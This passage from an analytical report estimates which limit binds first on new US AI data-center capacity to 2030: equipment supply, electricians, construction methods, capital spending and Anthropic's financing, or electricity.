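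The averages come from a Wood Mackenzie survey, as summarized by the law firm Foley & Lardner. For high-capacity transformers, pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years, and Tom's Hardware reports up to five. The wait for bushings comes from Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. The last two rows come from *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, another SemiAnalysis article (Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros, 2026).

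Five-year waits are the extreme, and the average of 128 weeks (about 29 months) is within the 24 to 30 months that Tom's Hardware gives as normal before 2020. The two sources probably cover different kinds of transformer, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much waits have grown. Prices are better evidence of a shortage. Power transformers cost about 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, and Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply would fall about 30% short of demand that year. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* mentions some recent improvement in waiting times, and Knuhtsen and colleagues also think the market has stabilized somewhat.

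Whether a long wait for equipment delays a data center depends on when the developer places the order. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that permits take 12 to 13 months and that a conventional building takes another 18 to 24. A developer who orders a large transformer when the permit process starts will receive it after about 29 months, roughly when crews need it for final tests. A developer who orders it when construction begins will still be waiting for it 5 to 11 months after the building is finished, or longer if construction is faster.

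The biggest companies therefore order equipment before they have a building to put it in. QTS, a large data-center developer, has about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas for equipment with long lead times. Manufacturers also ask for money in advance to hold a place in the queue, which small developers find harder to afford. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main equipment lines.

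Knuhtsen and colleagues warned in June 2026 that one type of cooling equipment, which they didn't name publicly, was likely to be the next big bottleneck. Backup generators are easier to do without, and Meta has left them out of many of its AI data centers.

Wood Mackenzie expects annual US sales of electrical equipment for data centers to rise from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, according to Marshall's *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (2026). Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026) reports that hyperscale sites' demand for padmount transformers is forecast to grow from 1,573 units in 2025 to 9,395 in 2030, and their demand for panel boards from 5,111 to over 30,500. Both grow almost exactly sixfold, so Wood Mackenzie probably multiplied a forecast of new capacity by a fixed amount of equipment per megawatt. These are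 estimates of what builders will want, and factories may not be able to make that much.

A new production line takes two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Power Magazine reports that manufacturers had announced nearly $1.8 billion of North American expansions by September 2025, but that Wood Mackenzie still expected the shortage of three-phase padmount transformers to get worse. Until 2028, most of the extra supply for data centers will have to come from abroad or from equipment that would otherwise have gone to other customers.

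### How much comes from China

Canada, Mexico and South Korea are the largest foreign suppliers of high-power transformers to the United States, but imports from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in all of 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. SemiAnalysis thinks that xAI uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan, and that few American companies will admit to buying Chinese equipment.

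China's role looks much smaller when measured in dollars. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that lobbies for domestic manufacturing, uses customs data to show that US transformer imports rose from $16.1 billion in 2020 to $35.4 billion in 2025, while China's share fell from about 27% to 10%. The customs category also includes the power converters in electronics, so the total value of China's sales could fall even if it sold many more large transformers.

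Some Chinese equipment may also arrive through other countries. Between 2020 and 2025, China's transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion a year, and American imports from Vietnam grew by almost as much. That is suggestive, but Vietnam has also attracted real factories. If every transformer from Vietnam were actually Chinese, China's share of US imports would rise only to 16%:

($3.6 billion + $2.1 billion) ÷ $35.4 billion ≈ 16%

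For switchgear, China's direct share is just 6%, and Mexico supplies 40%.

Batteries are a bigger risk. China supplied 59% of US lithium-ion battery imports in 2025, and it makes 99% of the cathode material for the type that data centers and grids mostly use. American factories have started making these batteries, with enough cells for about a third of the domestic market, but they still need Chinese cathode material.

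A tariff on electrical equipment would do little to stop construction. The equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data center, so even a 50% tariff on all of it would raise the total by less than 5%. An export ban by China or an import ban by the United States would be more serious, because other suppliers are already booked for years. Owners can reduce their need for batteries by accepting more downtime, but they can't run a campus without transformers.

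### How many workers does a gigawatt need?

Estimates of the workforce at Stargate Abilene vary with the date. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives about 3,000 workers in July 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives over 5,000, and Bontigui and colleagues put the peak at over 9,000. Most large projects have fewer workers, typically 1,500 to 3,000 at peak, according to ThinkSet, a magazine from the consulting firm BRG.

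Bontigui and colleagues also estimate labor from the bottom up. Fitting out an AI data center, which means installing its mechanical and electrical systems, takes about 12,000 hours of on-site work per megawatt. A 50 MW hall therefore needs 600,000 hours, with about 300 workers at peak. Fitting out 20 such halls at once, a gigawatt in total, would take about 6,000 people, not counting those who prepare the ground and put up the buildings. That is broadly consistent with the 9,000 workers at Abilene.

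Electricians account for 30–40% of construction hours at a data center, and the United States has roughly 800,000 of them. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies about 30 GW of new US capacity in 2027. The table gives two estimates of the workforce, both of which treat that figure as IT capacity.

| Basis | Workers for 30 GW a year | Electricians | Share of US electricians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 fit-out hours per MW, 2,000 hours per worker a year | 180,000 | 54,000–72,000 | 7–9% |
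| Abilene's peak workforce | 315,000 | 95,000–126,000 | 12–16% |

The first estimate is too low because it leaves out the groundwork and the building. The second divides 9,000 workers by about 0.86 GW, Abilene's planned IT capacity at a PUE of 1.4. It holds if a campus takes two years to build and employs half its peak workforce on average. Using Goldman's 36 GW instead of 30 GW would raise both estimates by about a fifth.

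If everyone worked 50 hours a week instead of 40, a project would need 20% fewer workers. But new power plants, transmission lines and chip factories need many of the same people, and the table doesn't include that demand.

The table also treats the country as one labor market, but gigawatt campuses are often built where few electricians live. According to IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*, an article from the electricians' union, Meta expects 5,000 construction jobs at its campus in northern Louisiana. If electricians fill 30–40% of those jobs, the campus will need 1,500 to 2,000 of them. The local branch has 500 members, and nearly all who want work already have it, so most of the workers will have to travel. SemiAnalysis's own labor model projects a national shortage of electricians starting in 2027, worst in states such as Texas and Ohio. The model assumes that each gigawatt will keep needing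 about as much labor as it does today.

OpenAI told the White House in fall 2025 that its planned data centers would need about 20% of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, Quartz reports. That seems high for one company, unless OpenAI counted everyone who will work on the sites over several years.

So far, the workforce has been growing quickly. American contractors who work on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on houses lost 27,800 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). Raising annual additions from 21 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2027 would take another 54,000 to 95,000 workers at the rates in the table. The industry could probably find that many if most new recruits went to data centers.

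### What the shortage costs

Data centers attract workers by paying more. Crusoe raised wages by 30% to bring people to Abilene. A master electrician there told CNBC that data-center jobs pay at least three times what he can offer, and that one local company lost 42 workers in a day, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). The threefold pay gap is one electrician's account, and national figures show a much smaller effect. Osmonbekov cites a KPMG analysis that found pay at non-residential electrical contractors rose 6.7% in the year to early 2026, compared with 2.6% at residential ones.

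Data-center construction is slowing other builders. A homebuilder in Abilene told The Texas Tribune that his houses now take two months longer to finish. High mortgage rates have also reduced homebuilding, which has made it easier for data centers to recruit. If homebuilding recovers, data centers will face more competition for workers.

AI companies can afford much higher wages than these. Overtime and other premiums bring an electrician's effective cost on site to about $63 an hour. If every fit-out worker cost that much:

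12,000 hours × $63 ≈ $0.76 million per MW

These wages are 2% of the $38 million it costs to build and equip a megawatt of IT capacity. Tripling them would add $1.5 million, or 4%. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that opening a month earlier is worth about $0.5 million per megawatt to a company that owns the chips, which is roughly what the chips lose in value in a month. Tripled wages would therefore pay for themselves if they brought the opening forward by three months and the power and chips were ready by then.

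But higher pay doesn't shorten training. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts in early 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032, although apprentices do useful work long before then. About a fifth of electricians are over 55. If they retire over the next ten years, around 16,000 apprentices will have to qualify each year just to replace them.

### How fast crews can build

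Bontigui and colleagues divide the construction of a conventional 50 MW building into four stages:

- groundwork, 4–6 months
- structure and shell, 2.5–4.5 months
- mechanical and electrical fit-out, 7–11 months
- testing, 3–8 months

Crews work on many buildings at once, so a gigawatt campus doesn't take 20 times as long to build. This is why the fastest sites in Epoch AI's data can reach a gigawatt in one to two years, and why they need such a large workforce at the peak.

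Published building times depend heavily on what counts as the start and the finish. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that Amazon began construction at New Carlisle in September 2024 and had seven buildings running within seven months, close to Dylan Patel's figure of eight months for an Amazon data center. The seven months leave out land preparation. Epoch AI's record of the site begins with land clearing in February 2024 and lists the first seven buildings as operational in June 2025, 16 months later. Epoch AI inferred the June date from the finished roofs, so the buildings may have started running somewhat earlier.

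The industry seems to be getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects due in 2025, totaling 9 GW of capacity, which its analysts tracked weekly by satellite. The median building time was five months shorter than older planning models assumed, and large campuses were built as quickly as small ones. SynMax attributes this to standard designs, better control of supply chains and temporary structures. The comparison covers only projects that broke ground, so it doesn't count time spent waiting for permits or power.

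### Simpler buildings and factory-built modules

Much of the recent gain in speed has come from simpler buildings. CloudHQ's two-story data center in Ashburn, Virginia, took 18 to 20 months, even though its concrete panels came from a factory. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, QTS used a steel frame for a 420 MW phase and delivered the building in about 11 months. In Abilene, crews enclosed each building in under eight weeks with about 672 factory-made panels. These single-story designs need more land, but land is cheap in most places where AI companies now build.

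Meta has gone further and put computers in tent-like, fabric-covered halls. Eight were standing at its Prometheus campus in Ohio by April 2026, nine months after Meta announced the plan. The tents save time only on the shell, since crews still have to install and test the power and cooling. Fabric also won't last as long as concrete or steel.

The fit-out uses far more labor, so the larger savings come from moving that work into factories. Workers there assemble transformers, switchgear, batteries and pipes into room-sized modules, test them, and truck them to the site, where a smaller crew connects them. The factory can build modules while other crews prepare the ground.

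Bontigui and colleagues modeled a 50 MW hall built in different ways. Moving only the power equipment into modules would make the hall ready about 22% sooner. Moving nearly everything would have larger effects:

- fit-out work on site falls from 12,000 to 4,500 hours per megawatt, or 63%
- licensed electricians' hours on site fall by about 85%
- construction takes 12–18 months, about 36% less than with fully conventional methods
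- the cost excluding chips falls from $14.6 million to $13.5 million per megawatt

These results come from a model, and the evidence from finished buildings is more mixed. Amazon's Houdini project, which installs the interior of data halls as prebuilt sections, has cut that step from up to 15 weeks to two or three. But some operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that modules were unreliable and had not performed as promised. When crews have to repair a module on site, they can lose all the time it was supposed to save. Manufacturers' claims of 50–85% faster construction usually cover a single step.

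Testing is hard to shorten because the grid connection, generators and batteries come together only on site. Engineers have to run everything at once and simulate failures, such as the loss of one power supply. Some developers who promise a data center in six to nine months meet that schedule partly by cutting these tests, so more faults appear after the computers are running.

Transport is another difficulty. A module wider than about 16 feet can require a separate bridge review in every state it crosses, and each review takes one to three weeks. Modules save labor, but they don't ease the equipment shortage because they contain the same transformers and switchgear as any other data center.

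### From delays to a ceiling

In 2027, these limits look more likely to raise costs and delay projects than to stop growth. Developers ordered much of the equipment long ago, and the industry needs about as many extra workers as it added in the past year. But a developer who orders a large transformer now could wait until 2029 or later to receive it.

By 2030, labor could impose a real ceiling. SemiAnalysis forecasts that US companies will add 84 GW that year. With today's methods, that would take 150,000 to 350,000 electricians, or 19–44% of all those in the country. Suppose instead that the workforce kept growing by 80,600 people a year and that all of them went to data centers. At 6,000 to 10,500 workers per gigawatt, each year's recruits could build another 8 to 13 GW annually. Starting from 30 GW in 2027, the ceiling in 2030 would be:

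30 + 3 × (8 to 13) ≈ 54 to 69 GW a year

Since power plants and factories would take some of those recruits, the true figure would be lower.

Modules could let builders add much more capacity with the same amount of labor. The 360 million hours of fit-out work needed for 30 GW with conventional methods would be enough for 44 GW if half of the new capacity used full modules, and for 80 GW if all of it did. SemiAnalysis expects modular construction to account for just over 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028, but that includes sites that use modules for only part of the work. Module factories would also have to grow quickly. Vertiv's customers already wait more than a year, and the largest manufacturers have begun to favor big projects when allocating production.

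## Can spending keep growing fast enough?

The largest technology companies now spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses bring in. Further growth in AI data centers therefore increasingly depends on money from lenders and shareholders.

### What a gigawatt costs

In 2025, Epoch AI put the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, labor, the building, and its power and cooling equipment. A gigawatt of servers needs about 1.14 GW of IT capacity, because switches and management computers also draw power, and about 1.5 GW of facility power. The same $44 billion is therefore roughly $39 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, or $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which matches Epoch AI's other estimates.

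Banks and analysts give a wider range. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate from the research firm Bernstein, and Benzinga's *Nvidia's 'Jensen Math' Of $50 Billion Revenue Per GW* (2025) reports one from Barclays. Dylan Patel gave a newer figure in August 2026.

| Estimate | $ billion per GW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per GW of facility power | 30 | Whole site with chips |
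| Bernstein, 2025 | 35 | Whole site, nearly a third of it mechanical and electrical systems |
| Epoch AI, per GW of IT capacity | 38 | Whole site with chips |
| Barclays, 2025 | 50–60 | Whole site, 65–70% of it computing and networking |
| Patel, 2026 | 40–50 | Servers, networking and optical links only |

Barclays assumes higher prices than Epoch AI for both hardware ($33–42 billion) and the rest ($15–21 billion). Patel's figure leaves out the building, which would add about $12 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Memory had also become much more expensive by the time he gave his figure.

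Another difference is who pays for the power plant. When a data center draws from the grid, its developer pays for a substation, while the utility pays for the plant and recovers the money through its rates. Generating power on-site adds about $5 billion per gigawatt to the developer's costs.

### From gigawatts to dollars

The table multiplies Patel's forecast of new capacity by a low and a high cost and compares the results with his forecast of capital expenditure (capex).

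| Year | New capacity (GW) | At $38 billion per GW | At $50 billion per GW | Patel's capex forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | Just over $1 trillion |
| 2027 | 50 | $1.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion | About $2 trillion |
| 2028 | 70 | $2.7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $3–4 trillion, including energy and suppliers' factories |

Companies pay for buildings and turbines well before the chips arrive, so a growing industry spends more in a year than that year's new capacity costs. Suppose that a gigawatt costs $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for everything else, and that developers pay the $12 billion a year early. Spending in 2027 would then be:

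50 × $26 billion + 70 × $12 billion ≈ $2.1 trillion

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, or about 70% of Patel's world total. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the quarter went to its cloud business.

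The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast of AI capex for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Microsoft has since cut its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity to it.

The four companies have not published totals for 2027, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. If the four still account for 70% of the world total, worldwide spending will be $1.4–1.9 trillion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 38 to 49 GW, less than Patel's 50 GW.

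### Spending overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company collects from its business after paying its running costs. Subtracting capex from it gives free cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capex with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. It fitted exponential trends to data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Combined capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, making the companies' combined free cash flow negative. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier could move that date by a quarter either way.

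The forecast was about right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex and collected $542.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), capex overtook the amount collected in the second quarter. In the third quarter, even the four companies other than Oracle had a combined deficit of $26 billion.

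| Company | When Epoch AI's trends cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |

Alphabet and Meta crossed earlier than their trends implied, but a single quarter can be unrepresentative. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of AI chips to sell. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter.

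All five companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its useful life. They have covered the shortfall by borrowing, selling shares and returning less money to shareholders. Advisor Perspectives reports that they issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. Ehsan found that they cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over nine months. They have little left to cut, so they will need outside money to cover most of any further shortfall.

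The shortfall could grow very quickly. Suppose that capex and operating cash flow are both $750 billion in 2026 and that Epoch AI's growth rates continue:

- 2027: capex of $1.28 trillion and cash flow of $0.92 trillion, a gap of about $350 billion
- 2028: capex of $2.17 trillion and cash flow of $1.13 trillion, a gap of about $1 trillion

If the five companies kept borrowing at the early-2026 rate of about $400 billion a year, they could fill the gap in 2027 but less than half of it in 2028. In Patel's own model, the whole industry spends $11 trillion on capex from 2024 to 2029 and finances about $5 trillion of it with debt.

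### How Anthropic borrowed for a gigawatt

AI companies without a hyperscaler's cash can use other companies' credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of a $50 billion buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors financed the chips and the buildings separately.

For the chips, investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, which buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never lend it long before they have the hardware as collateral.

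Broadcom, which supplies the chips, supports $30 billion of this debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and must cover most of what those lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest group of supported lenders receives 5.75% interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom's support, and they are repaid only after the supported lenders.

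Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion, before construction began, for buildings that will hold 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, still carries a 7.75% interest rate, which may reflect the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

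The building debt is $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Adding the chip debt brings the total to about $45 billion, or somewhat less because the chips need more than a gigawatt. These figures are loans rather than full costs, but they suggest that $38 billion is now a low estimate for a gigawatt of IT capacity.

### How far can these loans stretch?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Investors arranged much of the loan money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, which supports this conclusion. Anthropic has since raised more money easily, receiving $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing in November and $26.0 billion from a private share sale, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That would pay outright for about 3 GW at $38 billion per GW.

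Anthropic still relies heavily on its suppliers for funding. The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC, all of which benefit when AI companies buy more computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover chip rent. The interest compounds instead of requiring cash payments. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so some of that money may be unavailable if growth falls short.

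Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same kind of deal for more than 20 GW by 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, chips for 20 GW would cost almost $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share as before, it would guarantee about $600 billion in total, though repayments would reduce the amount outstanding at any one time. A slump in AI demand would reduce Broadcom's chip sales just as lenders called on its guarantees. Epoch AI's best evidence of lending without a guarantee is the $4.5 billion, less than 1% of the cost of chips for 20 GW.

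Some cloud companies take a different view from Epoch AI. A sponsored article in The Information calls capital the real bottleneck, though the executives it quotes mostly describe a timing problem. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said capital markets will always finance construction for customers with strong credit, and Lambda's finance chief called the difficulty one of "choreography". Smaller companies without such customers have more trouble borrowing.

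### Anthropic's promises and its revenue

Anthropic's November filing shows how much this system depends on future revenue. The company's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, along with $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

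The filing also lists about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades. That is 13 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the quarter. Its customers have made no comparable commitments, and Kahn warns that they can leave at any time (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

Anthropic's bills for the next year look manageable. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put the company's longer-term commitments at about $46 billion for the year to September 2027. Two agreements with SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice, would cost another $37 billion a year at full delivery. The total, $83 billion, is more than the $68 billion that Anthropic would collect if its revenue stopped growing. But even before its listing, Anthropic had $147 billion of cash, investments and available credit.

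The larger risk comes later. Cape Fear Advisors found $213.8 billion of arrangements that Anthropic or its partners can terminate, or that depend on partners obtaining financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. Anthropic owns little of its infrastructure. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and it had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). If lenders lost confidence in Anthropic, many of its landlords might be unable to build.

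### Interest rates and the life of a chip

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT capacity costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and a return on the money invested. A company that rents out the computers for $11 billion a year therefore earns about $2.5 billion more than it needs to cover both.

Patel reports that Meta has recently borrowed at 5–6%, and guesses that it would be willing to pay 8%. An increase of 2.5 percentage points on $38 billion would raise interest by up to $0.95 billion a year. That is small compared with the $50 billion that Anthropic has earned per gigawatt at its best, but it is more than a third of the rental company's margin. Higher rates would stop ordinary cloud companies long before they stopped the leading AI companies. They would also hurt homebuyers, banks and indebted governments, and Patel expects this to increase political opposition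 to data centers.

Owners also have to guess how long their chips will stay useful. Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost falls to $7 billion if computing equipment lasts seven years, and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three. At the higher cost, the same rental business would lose $2 billion a year.

Patel expects companies to add 150 GW from 2026 to 2028. At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, those data centers would have to earn almost $1.3 trillion a year to cover their costs. That is 19 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, though some of the money could come from better advertising or other products rather than sales of AI.

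Shareholders are already less patient. Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results, although its revenue beat expectations (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). 王 reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day drop since the company went public. Weak advertising sales and investment losses contributed, so the drop was not only a reaction to data-center spending. S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

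### Seventy percent a year until 2030

If world spending started at $1 trillion in 2026 and grew by 70% a year, it would reach:

$1 trillion × 1.7⁴ ≈ $8.4 trillion in 2030

Dwarkesh Patel describes $10 trillion as close to a tenth of the world economy. On that basis, this level of spending would be about 8% of world output. If world output reached $140 trillion by 2030, the share would be 6%. In 2026, spending is just under 1% of world output.

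The change would be greater in the United States. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. Four more years of 70% annual growth would raise that share to about 10%, if the economy grew 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

Lenders and shareholders would probably not provide that much unless AI revenue grew at a similar pace. With slower growth of 40% a year, spending would reach $3.8 trillion in 2030, or about 3% of a $140 trillion world economy. At $38–50 billion per gigawatt, that would still pay for 77 to 101 GW of new capacity in a year.

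## Which limit binds first?

By a rough calculation, electricity is the tightest limit on new US data centers in every year from 2026 to 2030. In 2027, though, chips, money and construction crews are nearly as limiting, so small errors in the calculation could change which limit is tightest.

### The limits side by side

The table gives every ceiling in gigawatts of new IT capacity a year in the United States. Chipmakers and investors serve the whole world, so the table assigns 70% of the chips and money to the United States. Patel gave that figure as the US share of new AI capacity, measured in watts, in his August interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. Each entry is a middle estimate with a rough range, and an asterisk marks the weakest estimates.

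| Year | Chips | Power | Construction | Finance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 17 (13–21) | 10 (8–11)* | 21* | 16 (14–18) | Power |
| 2027 | 32 (21–40)* | 23 (19–27) | 30 | 24 (22–26) | Power |
| 2028 | 57 (43–64) | 31 (19–43)* | 41 (38–43) | 38 (30–45)* | Power |
| 2029 | 69 (52–78) | 31 (19–43)* | 51 (46–56) | 60 (43–76)* | Power |
| 2030 | 80 (60–90) | 37 (28–46)* | 62 (54–69) | 95 (60–130)* | Power |

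Each column depends on a few assumptions:

- **Chips.** The 2027 figure adds an assumed 8 GW of Blackwell systems worldwide to the estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer output. From 2028, two-thirds of the EUV tools in place at the start of the year make AI chips, with a range from half to three-quarters. This gives 81 GW worldwide in 2028 and 99 GW in 2029. Patel's upper bound for 2028 is 80 GW, and he expects 90–100 GW in 2029.
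- **Power.** This is the sum of new grid supply, on-site plants and flexible demand. For 2028 and 2029, the low end counts only on-site equipment that developers had ordered by September 2026, and the high end assumes another year of orders at 20 GW a quarter. For 2030, manufacturers deliver 25–50 GW of on-site equipment.
- **Construction.** Crews build 30 GW in 2027, and each year's recruits then add 8 to 13 GW. The 2026 entry is only SemiAnalysis's forecast of what will open.
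- **Finance.** World spending starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and grows by 40–70% a year. After 2026, a gigawatt costs $45 billion, about what Anthropic's lenders financed.

Only the 2026 row can be checked so far, and its power entry looks too low. SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW to open in the United States this year, twice that entry. Goldman's forecast of 13.6 GW is closer to the entry, since it would be about 10 GW of IT capacity if Goldman counts facility power. Spare grid capacity and new sites that start below full power probably also explain part of the gap. They could make the power estimates for later years too low, at least until the spare capacity is gone.

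### How the answer changes

If grid planners lowered reserve margins by five percentage points over three years, they would free about 30 GW of facility power in total, or roughly 8 GW of IT capacity in each of those years. The table shows how this and a few other changes affect the middle estimates.

| Year | Change | Lowest limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | None | Power, 23 GW |
| 2027 | Thinner grid reserves | Finance, 24 GW |
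| 2027 | Thinner reserves, 70% growth in spending and $38 billion per gigawatt | Construction, 30 GW |
| 2027 | TSMC's output at the low end of the range | Chips, 21 GW |
| 2030 | None | Power, 37 GW |
| 2030 | Plentiful on-site generators | Construction, 62 GW |
| 2030 | Plentiful generators, and half of new capacity in factory-built modules | Chips, 80 GW |

In the third row, all four limits fall between 30 and 32 GW, so easing any one of them alone would add at most 2 GW. The gaps between the limits are wider by 2030. Chips become the lowest limit that year only if developers have already solved their power and labor problems and spending grows faster than 40% a year.

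The US power supply doesn't limit data centers in other countries, however. If chipmakers produced 45 GW of systems in 2027 and the United States could run only 23 GW, other countries would have to take 22 GW instead of the 13 or 14 GW that a 30% share would give them. The extra 8 or 9 GW would have to wait for a site or go somewhere that hadn't planned for it. Musk's figure of 15 GW of idle chips in 2027 is higher, but he blames transformers, wiring and cooling rather than power plants.

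### Electricity or chips?

CSIS argued in about early 2025 that electricity was the first limit, based mostly on how developers behaved. They cared more about getting power quickly than about its price or the cost of land. In Northern Virginia, some faced waits of up to seven years for power. Hyperscalers already had more chips than they could power. CSIS also cites xAI's rental of gas generators in Memphis, which cost much more than grid power. The rental shows how badly xAI wanted electricity, but also that a company willing to pay could get it.

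The research firm Gartner (2026) likewise considers AI capacity "now constrained by power availability". It expects the electricity used by AI servers to rise by 80 TWh in 2026 and 83 TWh in 2027. A fixed annual limit would produce nearly equal increases like these. But SemiAnalysis forecasts that about 40 GW of new capacity will enter service between the middle of 2026 and the middle of 2027, which would use about 245 TWh a year at 70% of capacity. Ordinary servers and cooling would use some of that, but not enough to explain the threefold difference.

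Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think processors and memory could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028, because so many data centers are already under construction. In March, Patel compared the search for the bottleneck to whack-a-mole, according to Wallstreetcn's *The computing power bottleneck has shifted from CoWoS to EUV* (2026). He expected EUV tools to be the eventual limit. He thought power would not be, because developers can turn to substitutes such as modified aircraft engines.

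The IEA's November outlook doesn't choose between them. It blames delays in grid connections together with shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

CSIS and Patel disagree largely because they were writing about different places and periods. CSIS was describing the United States in 2025, while Patel was arguing that power won't limit the world as a whole by the end of the decade. Developers can get electricity from a dozen kinds of generator, or move to another country, but only ASML makes EUV tools. The remaining dispute is over how fast the supply of on-site generators can grow. If developers keep ordering 20 GW a quarter and factories deliver on time, the high end of the power estimate for 2028 is 43 GW, enough for the 42 GW that SemiAnalysis's forecast implies. If orders stop or factories fall behind, power will remain the limit, as CSIS argued, for longer than SemiAnalysis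 expects.

### How to tell which limit binds

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't use because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. Stored chips are the most direct evidence that buildings or electricity are the limit, while finished, powered buildings with no servers would suggest that the limit is chips. Companies rarely publish how many chips they have in storage or how much powered space is empty, so analysts also watch prices.

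| Sign | Too few powered buildings | Too few chips | Too little demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with nowhere to run | Many | Few | Many |
| Powered buildings without servers | Few | Many | Many |
| Rental price of running chips | High | High | Falling |
| Resale price of turbines | High | Low | Falling |
| Price of memory | Falling | High | Falling |

A high rental price shows that working computers are scarce but not why, so it has to be read with the other signs. Turbine and memory prices are also imperfect signs, because utilities buy turbines and phone makers buy memory too.

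### The signs in late 2026

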